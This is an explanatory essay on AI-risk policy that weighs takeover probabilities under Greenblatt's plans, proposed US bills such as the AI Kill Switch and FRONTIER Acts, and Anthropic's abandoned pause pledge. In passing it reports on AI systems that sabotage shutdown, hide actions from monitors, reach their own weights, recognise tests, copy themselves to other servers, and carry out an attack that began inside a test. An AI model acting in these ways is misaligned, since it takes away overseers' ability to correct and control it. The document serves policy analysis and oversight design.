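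The expected benefit of a measure is the chance that someone adopts it multiplied by how much it would then reduce the risk. A treaty that would lower the risk by 30 percentage points but has a 1 percent chance of adoption has an expected benefit of 0.3 percentage points. A reporting rule that would lower the risk by half a point and has a 60 percent chance of adoption has the same expected benefit. People who favor different measures often disagree about these numbers, and they may also disagree about whether to predict the chance of adoption or try to change it.

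### Five levels of political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes what people could do about misalignment at five levels of political will, meaning how much governments and AI companies are willing to give up for safety. More political will gives developers more lead time, which is the time they can spend on safety work before they have to continue building more capable AI.

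| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and develop AI slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure time for concentrated safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend its lead on misalignment, then make a quick and possibly makeshift handover to AI |
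| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Use limited computing power to reduce risks, get research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. There are no past takeovers to check these estimates against, but they imply that a takeover is about ten times as likely when almost nobody tries to deal with misalignment. Taking into account how likely each scenario is as well as how dangerous it is, he still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

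Suppose one measure lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, but only in a scenario with a 5 percent chance of happening, so it lowers the total risk by 0.5 points. Another measure lowers the risk by only 2 points, but in a scenario with a 60 percent chance, so it lowers the total risk by 1.2 points. The second measure reduces the total risk more than twice as much because its scenario is much more likely.

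If a measure helps in several scenarios, its value is the sum of its benefits in each, weighted by how likely each scenario is. Suppose better protection of model weights lowers the risk by 3 points in the unlikely scenario (5%) and 1 point in the likely one (60%). It then lowers the overall risk by 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75 points.

Scenarios with strong political will also have less risk left to remove. Greenblatt estimates the risk under Plan A at 7 percent. If Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening, making it perfectly safe would lower the total risk by only 0.35 percentage points.

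These calculations treat political will as fixed, but advocacy can change it. By Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A would lower the total risk by 0.68 points. A campaign that moved 1.8 points would therefore lower the risk about as much as the measure that lowers it by 1.2 points. Plan A will stay unlikely if everyone responds to its low odds by working on Plans C and D.

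A real campaign would probably achieve less, since it is more likely to turn Plan D into Plan C than Plan E into Plan A. Some of the gap between 7 and 75 percent may also have other causes. For example, clear evidence of danger might persuade governments to cooperate and would also help researchers, but a campaign alone can't supply it.

Greenblatt accounts for advocacy, since creating political will is the main task in Plan E. A fair comparison of measures has to count both how much each one reduces risk within each scenario and how much it changes the probability of each scenario. The second effect is much harder to estimate, so it is easy to leave out.

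### Measures that many views support

In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, proposes a rule that needs fewer such estimates. He looks for measures that help, or are at least roughly neutral, according to many views of AI. Among those, he chooses the most neglected relative to the good they could do, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He would rather not rely on a contested position, such as that the world must pause indefinitely or that the United States must beat China.

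Four of the eleven priorities on his list deal directly with AI systems and their developers: faster research on alignment and control, outside testing combined with tracking of computing power, agreed danger lines with emergency plans and an off-switch, and better security at AI companies. He also wants people to prepare for an international slowdown and to stop any one company or country from dominating the others.

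Another priority is to protect against engineered pandemics, for instance by monitoring wastewater and stockpiling protective equipment. He also wants more work on questions that would arise after a successful transition, such as how to treat digital minds. The remaining three priorities are to prepare to use AI for all of this work, to inform and train more people, and to improve the list.

Todd recommends preparing for some contested policies. He is unsure whether a complete and indefinite pause would be feasible or even desirable, but he thinks an extra year when AI begins to accelerate its own development could reduce the risk significantly with little downside. So he wants people to work out now how a slowdown would operate and how each country would verify that the others were complying. People who oppose a slowdown today can accept this preparation more easily than the slowdown itself.

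Neglect matters because the next person usually adds more where few people are working. Suppose 1,000 people work on a project that lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, and 20 people work on one that lowers it by 0.5 points. The average person on the second project lowers the risk about 20 times as much as the average person on the first, although the first project lowers it more overall. Todd estimates that only tens of people in the world work on the questions that would follow a successful transition, compared with thousands on all his priorities combined.

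Todd's rule can exclude the best measure if people strongly disagree about it. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a measure would lower the risk by 10 points and a 70 percent chance that it would raise it by 1 point. On average, the measure lowers the risk by 2.3 points. A second measure would lower it by 1 point on either view. Todd's rule selects the second measure, even though the first lowers the risk more on average. The funder might still reasonably choose the second, because the probabilities are guesses and opponents of the first measure may work to undo it.

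The result also depends on whose views count. Todd looks for agreement among the people he most respects in the field, and most of them presumably take an intelligence explosion seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will escape human control, would probably support Todd's proposals on testing and whistleblowers but see less reason to prepare for a slowdown.

Acceptable measures may also not be enough, even when combined. If survival requires stopping every careless developer, and every way of doing so is contested, people who follow the rule will keep turning to other conditions. Todd says only that the measures on his list could together greatly improve the odds of success.

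### Amodei's outline for a law

Much of the American debate in late 2026 concerned an outline that Amodei published on 30 November. He proposed five principles for legislation on the most advanced AI, which Common Dreams summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it considered unsafe.
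3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, even if they followed the rules.

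The second principle repeats what he asked for in June. The fourth goes further, since companies would have to wait even if no test had found anything wrong.

#### Evaluators and audits

Companies have gone further in adopting evaluators than any other part of the outline. Anthropic has begun working with some, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports that Amodei wants evaluators to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and to confirm that they work as described.

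Zvi Mowshowitz praises companies' voluntary commitment to give evaluators access but writes that they haven't given all the access they promised. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and they find full access expensive and annoying. A law could specify what evaluators may see, which a voluntary commitment leaves to the company.

Mowshowitz has a similar concern about the risk assessments. He supports requiring them and having outsiders audit them, but he doesn't know how to write a requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He says Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping a separate policy. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test adds little unless failing has consequences. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model, but someone would still have to decide what counts as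 failing.

#### How much time the waiting period would gain

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of the fourth principle using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development. It finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days if companies adopted it. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

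At the rate in the earlier example, 126 well-used days would lower a 20 percent risk to about 18.1 percent. That is useful, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants could achieve much more.

The estimate depends on the model and covers only a fixed wait. Amodei would let an authority extend the wait considerably. If the pattern in Gould and Bostock's two results continued, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months for each new model. The power to extend may therefore matter more than the initial 60 to 90 days, and its value depends on who holds it and when they would use it.

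#### Too weak, too strong or not sincere

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, thinks the waiting periods are too short. He said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". This seems right about the 60-day wait but too strong about the fifth principle, since a high enough safety threshold could stop progress altogether. Amodei's outline doesn't specify the threshold, so the principle could have almost no effect or amount to a pause.

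Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone could set the threshold well. They argue that regulating models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Companies might then continue as before with official approval. Their argument is strongest for loss of control, because a model may behave differently during tests, and weaker for abilities that testers can observe directly, such as breaking into a computer system.

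Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them. He says the company has promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's ability to block a model unless it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. This would give a better idea of the five principles' chance of becoming law, though it wouldn't show whether they are sufficient.

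Trump opposes both slowing frontier AI development and any binding regulation of AI, so a law based on Amodei's principles would probably face a veto even if Anthropic sincerely lobbied for it.

### Two bills in committee

Members of the House of Representatives introduced two narrower bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Each has sponsors from both parties.

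#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year.

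According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company, rather than the government, would carry out an order under the Act, and officials could inspect it afterwards. An order could follow if an AI sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. Orders would have to be proportionate, so the first might only limit who can use the system or disable one of its abilities.

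Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the bill leaves out a period when loss of control may be especially likely.

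A kill switch also helps only while the developer controls the computers running the AI. Stephen Casper, who studies AI safety at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Mother Jones that he fears models may be only months away from copying themselves to other servers, where the proposed switches couldn't reach them. He also knows of no public evidence that companies have practised an emergency shutdown. The bill could still be valuable if it made them practise, because many dangerous incidents might happen before models can copy themselves to other servers.

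Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks the bill goes too far. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are much more likely to misuse the power, or create unforeseen problems with it, than to stop an emergency quickly. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety. Casper and Thierer have very different worries about AI, but both doubt that the switch would work in the emergency it is meant for.

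#### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill (H.R. 9925) is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Its requirements vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Companies that train frontier models would publish information about them, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work.

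The government would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach, supports it because competing reviewers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law. If the reviewers found a catastrophic risk, they would alert the secretary of commerce, who could stop the use of the model. But Fathom wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

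That limit matters for the risks that are hardest to observe. A reviewer might find that a company can't tell whether its model is scheming, but have no evidence that a catastrophe is close. The bill would be more useful if it let the government act on that finding alone.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says this approach would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from going further.

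The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date, but predicts it may not fully satisfy either safety advocates or large companies. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, called the act a "positive step".

#### Where the bills stand

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, and from January he will have more influence as chair of the House Democratic caucus. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

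The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would let states keep stronger protections, but a week later she hadn't released the text. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

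### A ban and a treaty

#### Sanders and Casar's ban

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the proposed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and begun reviewing models. The agency would monitor systems throughout their development, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The United States would also seek agreements with other countries to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere.

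The definition of superintelligence would largely determine what the ban does. The sponsors' summary includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) instead describes the first category as systems that exceed human ability.

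The difference matters because the best models already match or surpass people in important fields, according to an August report in Mother Jones. A court might find that a ban on systems that merely match people covers models close to those now in use. The ban would then stop development much earlier than a ban on AI that far exceeds the best humans, which may be what some supporters want.

The ban also faces the difficulty that Westover and Sheffield describe. Once the pause ended, advanced systems would need federal approval, so the agency would have to judge which ones were safe. It would also have to recognise a system approaching superintelligence before a company finished building it. The ban's advantage over Amodei's outline is that companies would have to wait while the agency learned to make these judgments.

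Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded the organisation Evitable, favours a total moratorium on frontier research and thinks only a substantial pause could make the risk acceptable. Amodei objects to a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely.

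Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would show whether his main disagreement with supporters of a ban is about politics or is one that diplomacy couldn't resolve.

The Los Angeles Times called the bill unlikely to pass when Sanders and Casar unveiled it in September, and Congress had not passed it by the end of November. Casar was still campaigning for it in response to Amodei's essay. The Democratic victory makes passage more likely, but Trump could still veto the bill.

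#### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project's proposal resembles Greenblatt's Plan A and has the same name. Under it, the United States and China would agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives around 2040 instead of within a few years. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the proposal's four principles, which Kokotajlo set out in an interview.

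One measure is to prohibit rapid progress driven by automated AI research. A second is to publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, including the training methods. A third is to let several companies and countries reach similar levels of AI ability, so that none gains an overwhelming advantage.

The fourth is to make the progress reversible. Countries will keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed they could race much faster than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to destroy the computing power the other has added since the agreement. A country might give its rival a kill switch for its new data centres, or build them in a third country where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

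Kokotajlo thinks the countries could verify the agreement, because about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that they could declare. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion. He believes a secret project using smuggled chips would be too slow to keep up with the open ones.

The proposal is much more demanding than Amodei's. Companies that hesitate to show evaluators their trade secrets would have to publish their training methods for rivals to read. Each government would also have to accept that a foreign power could destroy some of its most valuable infrastructure.

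Kokotajlo and his colleagues give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". This is about twice Greenblatt's 7 percent, but Greenblatt counts only an AI takeover, so their actual disagreement may be smaller.

Such a plan can still be worth working on. Suppose the risk is 50 percent without Plan A and 15 percent with it. A campaign that raised the plan's chance of happening by 5 percentage points would lower the total risk by 1.75 points. Research that cut the risk within Plan A from 15 to 10 percent would lower the total risk by 0.25 points if the plan has a 5 percent chance of happening, or by 1 point if it has a 20 percent chance. In this example, making the plan more likely reduces the total risk more than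 making it safer.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China too. Supporters could therefore act before a treaty is possible, by asking for limits on the share of computing power that companies use for research, for example 20 percent, with the rest reserved for serving customers.

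### What the new Congress could pass

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes normally needed to pass the Senate during the next two years. But overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. He calculates that even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives.

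Voters are less divided than these figures suggest. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. They might still oppose a particular rule, but this support suggests that legislators in both parties could vote for one without angering most of their voters.

He sees four ways for Congress to make progress despite a likely veto:

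- It could pass measures that both parties already like, such as protecting model weights from theft and strengthening export controls on chips. There may also be enough support for whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and kill switches.
- It could add provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use this to fund CAISSI, the government body he expects to regulate AI.
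- The Senate could question nominees for jobs that involve AI, and reject those whose views it finds unacceptable.
- Both houses could hold hearings and make company staff testify under oath about the models they are training, the computing power they are using and any safety tests they haven't published.

Protecting model weights scores well on both Greenblatt's weighting and Todd's rule. It helps at several levels of political will, because a theft could wipe out a lead of months or years. Wiblin also says nobody in Congress likes the present situation. But he suggests making companies fix their security before they train more powerful models, and Todd doubts that any AI company can currently protect itself from a determined national adversary. Taken literally, Wiblin's proposal would therefore stop frontier training until security improved, and some of its support might disappear once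 companies pointed this out.

Export controls are harder to justify by Todd's rule. Wiblin thinks they would strengthen America's position in treaty negotiations, but someone who puts cooperation with China first might expect them to make an agreement less likely.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Hearings wouldn't restrict companies directly, but they could give Congress evidence it needs to write better laws. An answer under oath would also be more reliable than a company's voluntary report, since lying could be a crime.

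Wiblin considers all this insufficient. He thinks AI development has to slow down while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. He believes a disaster is more likely than not without that time. He doesn't think there are enough votes in Congress to override a veto of a mandatory slowdown, so he wants California to take large steps in the meantime.

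Wiblin expects that it would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation to change Trump's mind or produce the necessary votes, perhaps an AI that nobody can fully shut down or one that disables critical infrastructure. Willingness to act could then be 10 or 100 times greater than it is now, but legislators would have little time and many would know little about AI. They might also want to punish companies as much as to reduce the risk. He therefore wants some people to draft good laws now, while others work on what is already possible.

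The value of these drafts depends on a shock that may never come or may come too late. But they would also be useful after a smaller incident. The AI Kill Switch Act is an example of what can go wrong without them. Its sponsors introduced it within two days of learning about the Hugging Face attack, and its wording appears to exclude that attack.

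## How a partial measure can raise the risk

The AI Kill Switch Act may not cover the attack that prompted it, which would make it weak but not necessarily harmful. Some partial measures, however, increase the danger. This can happen even when a measure works as designed, because companies, researchers and governments change their behaviour in response.

### The theory of the second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theory of the second best in 1956. It shows that when one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others does not necessarily improve the outcome. The best remaining option may even require breaking some of those other conditions.

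Suppose a monopoly makes a product that pollutes. Without competitors, it makes too little and charges too much, and it doesn't pay for the pollution. It sells 40 units, which are worth 2,400 to the company and its customers after production costs. Each unit does 30 worth of damage to the neighbours, or 1,200 in total, so society gains 1,200. The government then breaks up the monopoly but doesn't tax the pollution. The new companies sell 80 units, worth 3,200, but the damage doubles to 2,400, so society gains only 800. With a pollution tax as well, they would have sold 50 units and society would have gained 1,250. In this example, breaking up the monopoly helps society only if the government also taxes the pollution.

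A pause by one of two AI companies could raise the risk of catastrophe, even if a pause by both would lower it. For example, the risk might be 20 percent if both continue, 12 percent if both pause, and 22 percent if only the more careful one pauses.

The theorem applies to AI safety only as a warning. Lipsey and Lancaster worked with economic models in which the best outcome and its conditions are well defined, and nobody can define them for AI. They also showed only that meeting another condition may not help, a much weaker claim than that it usually does harm. The problem arises when the conditions affect each other, as competition and pollution do, but some safety measures are independent. Stockpiling protective equipment would help in a pandemic whether or not AI companies pause. Someone who predicts that a measure will backfire should therefore be able to say what people would do differently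 because of it, and why that would be worse.

### False assurance

A measure gives false assurance when it makes a dangerous system look safe enough to release. Suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Without a test, the company would let only a few customers use it, and a dangerous model would then have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent.

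Now suppose the company has a test that catches half of dangerous models, and it releases every model that passes to the public. A dangerous model released to the public has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 percent. The test has doubled the risk, even though a model that passes is only about half as likely to be dangerous as an untested one. To lower the risk, the test would have to catch more than 75 percent of dangerous models.

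But if the company would have released the model to the public anyway, the same test halves the risk, from 2 percent to 1 percent. So whether a weak test does harm depends on what the company would have done without it.

It is hard to establish that a partial measure raised the risk in a real case, such as the release of Astra. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", based on tests that Astra could often recognise as tests. People who heard only this description may have trusted the model too much. But OpenAI knew that its testers couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and it might have released the model without any tests. The tests may therefore have misled the public without affecting the decision to release.

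Strict rules can also produce false assurance, because they give a company a reason to avoid alarming conclusions. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out the safeguards it considers necessary as its models become more capable. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led a rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Under the old version, if the company had concluded that a model had crossed certain lines, it would have had to slow down or pause even if other companies did not. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

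Some of these decisions were close enough for pressure to affect them. That same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. But it said that such automation was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

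In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023), who has worked on AI standards, argues that companies should have to show that the risk is acceptably low. A company would first define how likely and how severe a harm it will accept, and "we don't know" would count as a failure. American nuclear regulators, for instance, require reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year. Campos wanted risk experts and forecasters to estimate similar figures for AI, such as the annual chance that a foreign state steals a particular kind of model.

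Such estimates would show how much risk a company is asking the public to accept. But for AI they would be mostly guesses, and a guess that looks precise can itself give false assurance. Campos replies that nuclear engineers also had little experience of failure when they began estimating risks, and that they improved with practice. In the meantime, a company can at least publish what its tests might miss and restrict a model when the results are unclear.

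### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also speed up the development of dangerous AI. For example, training with human feedback taught models to refuse some dangerous requests, but it also made them much better at following instructions. That helped turn them into popular products, which attracted more investment.

In the earlier example, a year of good safety work cut a 20 percent risk by a quarter. Suppose a new alignment technique lowers that risk to 19 percent but also brings dangerous AI three months closer. If researchers would have used those three months well, losing them raises the risk to about 20.4 percent. The technique reduces the overall risk only if it brings dangerous AI closer by less than about two months.

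A safety technique speeds up AI development less if someone else would soon have discovered it anyway, which is likely if it is profitable. Profit also gives careless companies a reason to use it. A technique with no commercial value wouldn't speed up AI development, but many companies might ignore it.

The same tension applies to Anthropic as a whole. Amodei wants the company to start a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices press rivals to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up.

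Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, despite many mistakes. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, and that some say it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic, so its record can't settle the question.

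#### Measuring progress on safety

Safetywashing means presenting general improvements in AI as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety tests, called benchmarks, make this easy. It compared dozens of chat models' scores on each benchmark with their general capabilities and the computing power used to train them. Scores on many of the benchmarks were highly correlated with general capabilities.

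If the correlation between capability and safety scores were 0.8, differences in capability would statistically account for 64 percent of the variation in safety scores (0.8 × 0.8). A company could then raise its safety score just by training a more capable model. The paper distinguishes such gains from differential safety progress, which improves safety more than it improves other properties.

A safety benefit can be real even if the benchmark that measures it correlates highly with capability. A model that gives fewer dangerous medical answers is safer even if the only reason is that it knows more medicine. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

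Barak's comparison of newer models from March 2026 also shows the link between capability and safety scores. Some of the improvement in safety scores may be real progress on safety, some may be a side effect of greater capability, and some may be better behaviour by models that recognise the test. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models of similar capability with and without a safety technique, then compare them on tests the models don't recognise.

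### Displacement to less careful developers

A rule that binds only careful developers can move AI development to less careful ones. The careful developers slow down, customers and researchers move to their rivals, and the most capable models then come from companies with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and that responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It also says that this hasn't happened yet.

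Whether displacement makes a rule harmful depends on how much work moves and how dangerous the rivals are. Suppose a careful company's next model would carry a 2 percent risk, and a rival's equivalent would carry 5 percent. A rule that stops the careful company removes 2 percentage points of risk. The rule raises total risk only if it increases the chance that the rival builds its model by more than 40 percentage points, since 0.4 × 5 is 2.

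Automation could make displacement worse. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. Rodriguez explains that if AI could do all of a rival's research, the rival might make several months' progress in that month and then keep widening its lead.

The argument is convenient for companies, since each can describe its rivals as less careful. A short delay may also do a company little harm. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced the six-week delay, according to Nolan, which suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company much. But share prices move for many reasons, and a year's delay could do more harm.

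A national law can make AI development less likely to shift between companies in the same country, but not less likely to move to other countries. This may be one reason to doubt a partial pause, and even Dickens, who favours pausing, isn't certain that it would help. Restrictions can also weaken defences against AI. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that limiting access may leave defenders without good tools.

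### The pledge to pause

Fear of displacement eventually led Anthropic to drop its best-known safety commitment. METR developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy with Karnofsky in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if it couldn't do so in time. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

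In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023), who helped draft Anthropic's policy, recommended scaling policies to people who wanted a pause. He argued that such a policy was more concrete than a general call to pause because it specified when the pause would begin and end. He thought companies would agree more readily to give up possible future profits than present ones, and that once most companies had made such commitments, governments could impose them on the rest.

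Other supporters were less confident that companies would do enough voluntarily. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought even early policies like Anthropic's meaningfully reduced the risk by making safeguards more urgent and a pause more likely. But he didn't consider them a substitute for regulation. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) also predicted that voluntary commitments would be insufficient.

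One reply to Hubinger's post objected that a company that decides for itself when to end a pause faces the same competitive pressure that made the pause necessary. The writer preferred the pause to last until the company had shown an outside body that resuming was safe.

#### The exception for careless rivals

Campos listed "a white knight clause that kills commitments" among the biggest failures of these policies. METR had suggested that a developer might continue its work if it believed less careful rivals posed an unacceptable danger, had tried everything else, and said openly that its own work was no longer safe.

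According to Williams and Freund, the exception in Anthropic's first policy covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections.

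Rodriguez reports that OpenAI added its own exception to its safety framework in 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. She attributes the exception to competition, since a company that holds back can lose customers, investors and its best researchers to rivals.

#### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Anthropic removed the pledge to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high. Politicians had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

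Some of the later safeguards might have been impossible for one company to provide. RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

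Karnofsky thinks the original plan overlooked how long uncertainty about the risk could last. Nine months after Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company paused alone during such a period, he expects most people would see the pause as a false alarm.

Anthropic kept some narrower commitments. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match their safety. A delay in either case is unlikely to help a careless rival. But Anthropic decides whether these conditions apply, and a company whose rivals are only a few months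 behind may rarely be clearly in the lead.

#### Whether the pledge did harm

Karnofsky says the policy made Anthropic much better at blocking attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons, because people across the company had to cooperate to meet a public goal. He isn't sure that this goal deserved so much effort. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

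The main harm may have been to people who relied on the pledge. Karnofsky says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a central goal of these policies, though he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But Hubinger had recommended the policies as a better way to get a pause. Anyone who followed this advice instead of campaigning for a law supported a pledge that lasted 29 months and never led to a pause. Nobody knows how many people did this, or whether they would have achieved more by campaigning.

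Williams and Freund think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that the company would keep the pledge, and they prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcome its new public safety goals and regular risk reports, but worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

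The loss of trust could also make later agreements harder. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. A pause by several companies would depend on each believing the others' promises, at least until someone can verify them.

Anthropic has still shown restraint without the pledge. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that, besides delaying the training of its next model, the company held back the general release of new models until it had improved the software that detects misuse. An April update to its policy had made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. This freedom is useful if the company's judgement is good, but nobody else can count on the company to use it.

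### Losing support for stronger measures

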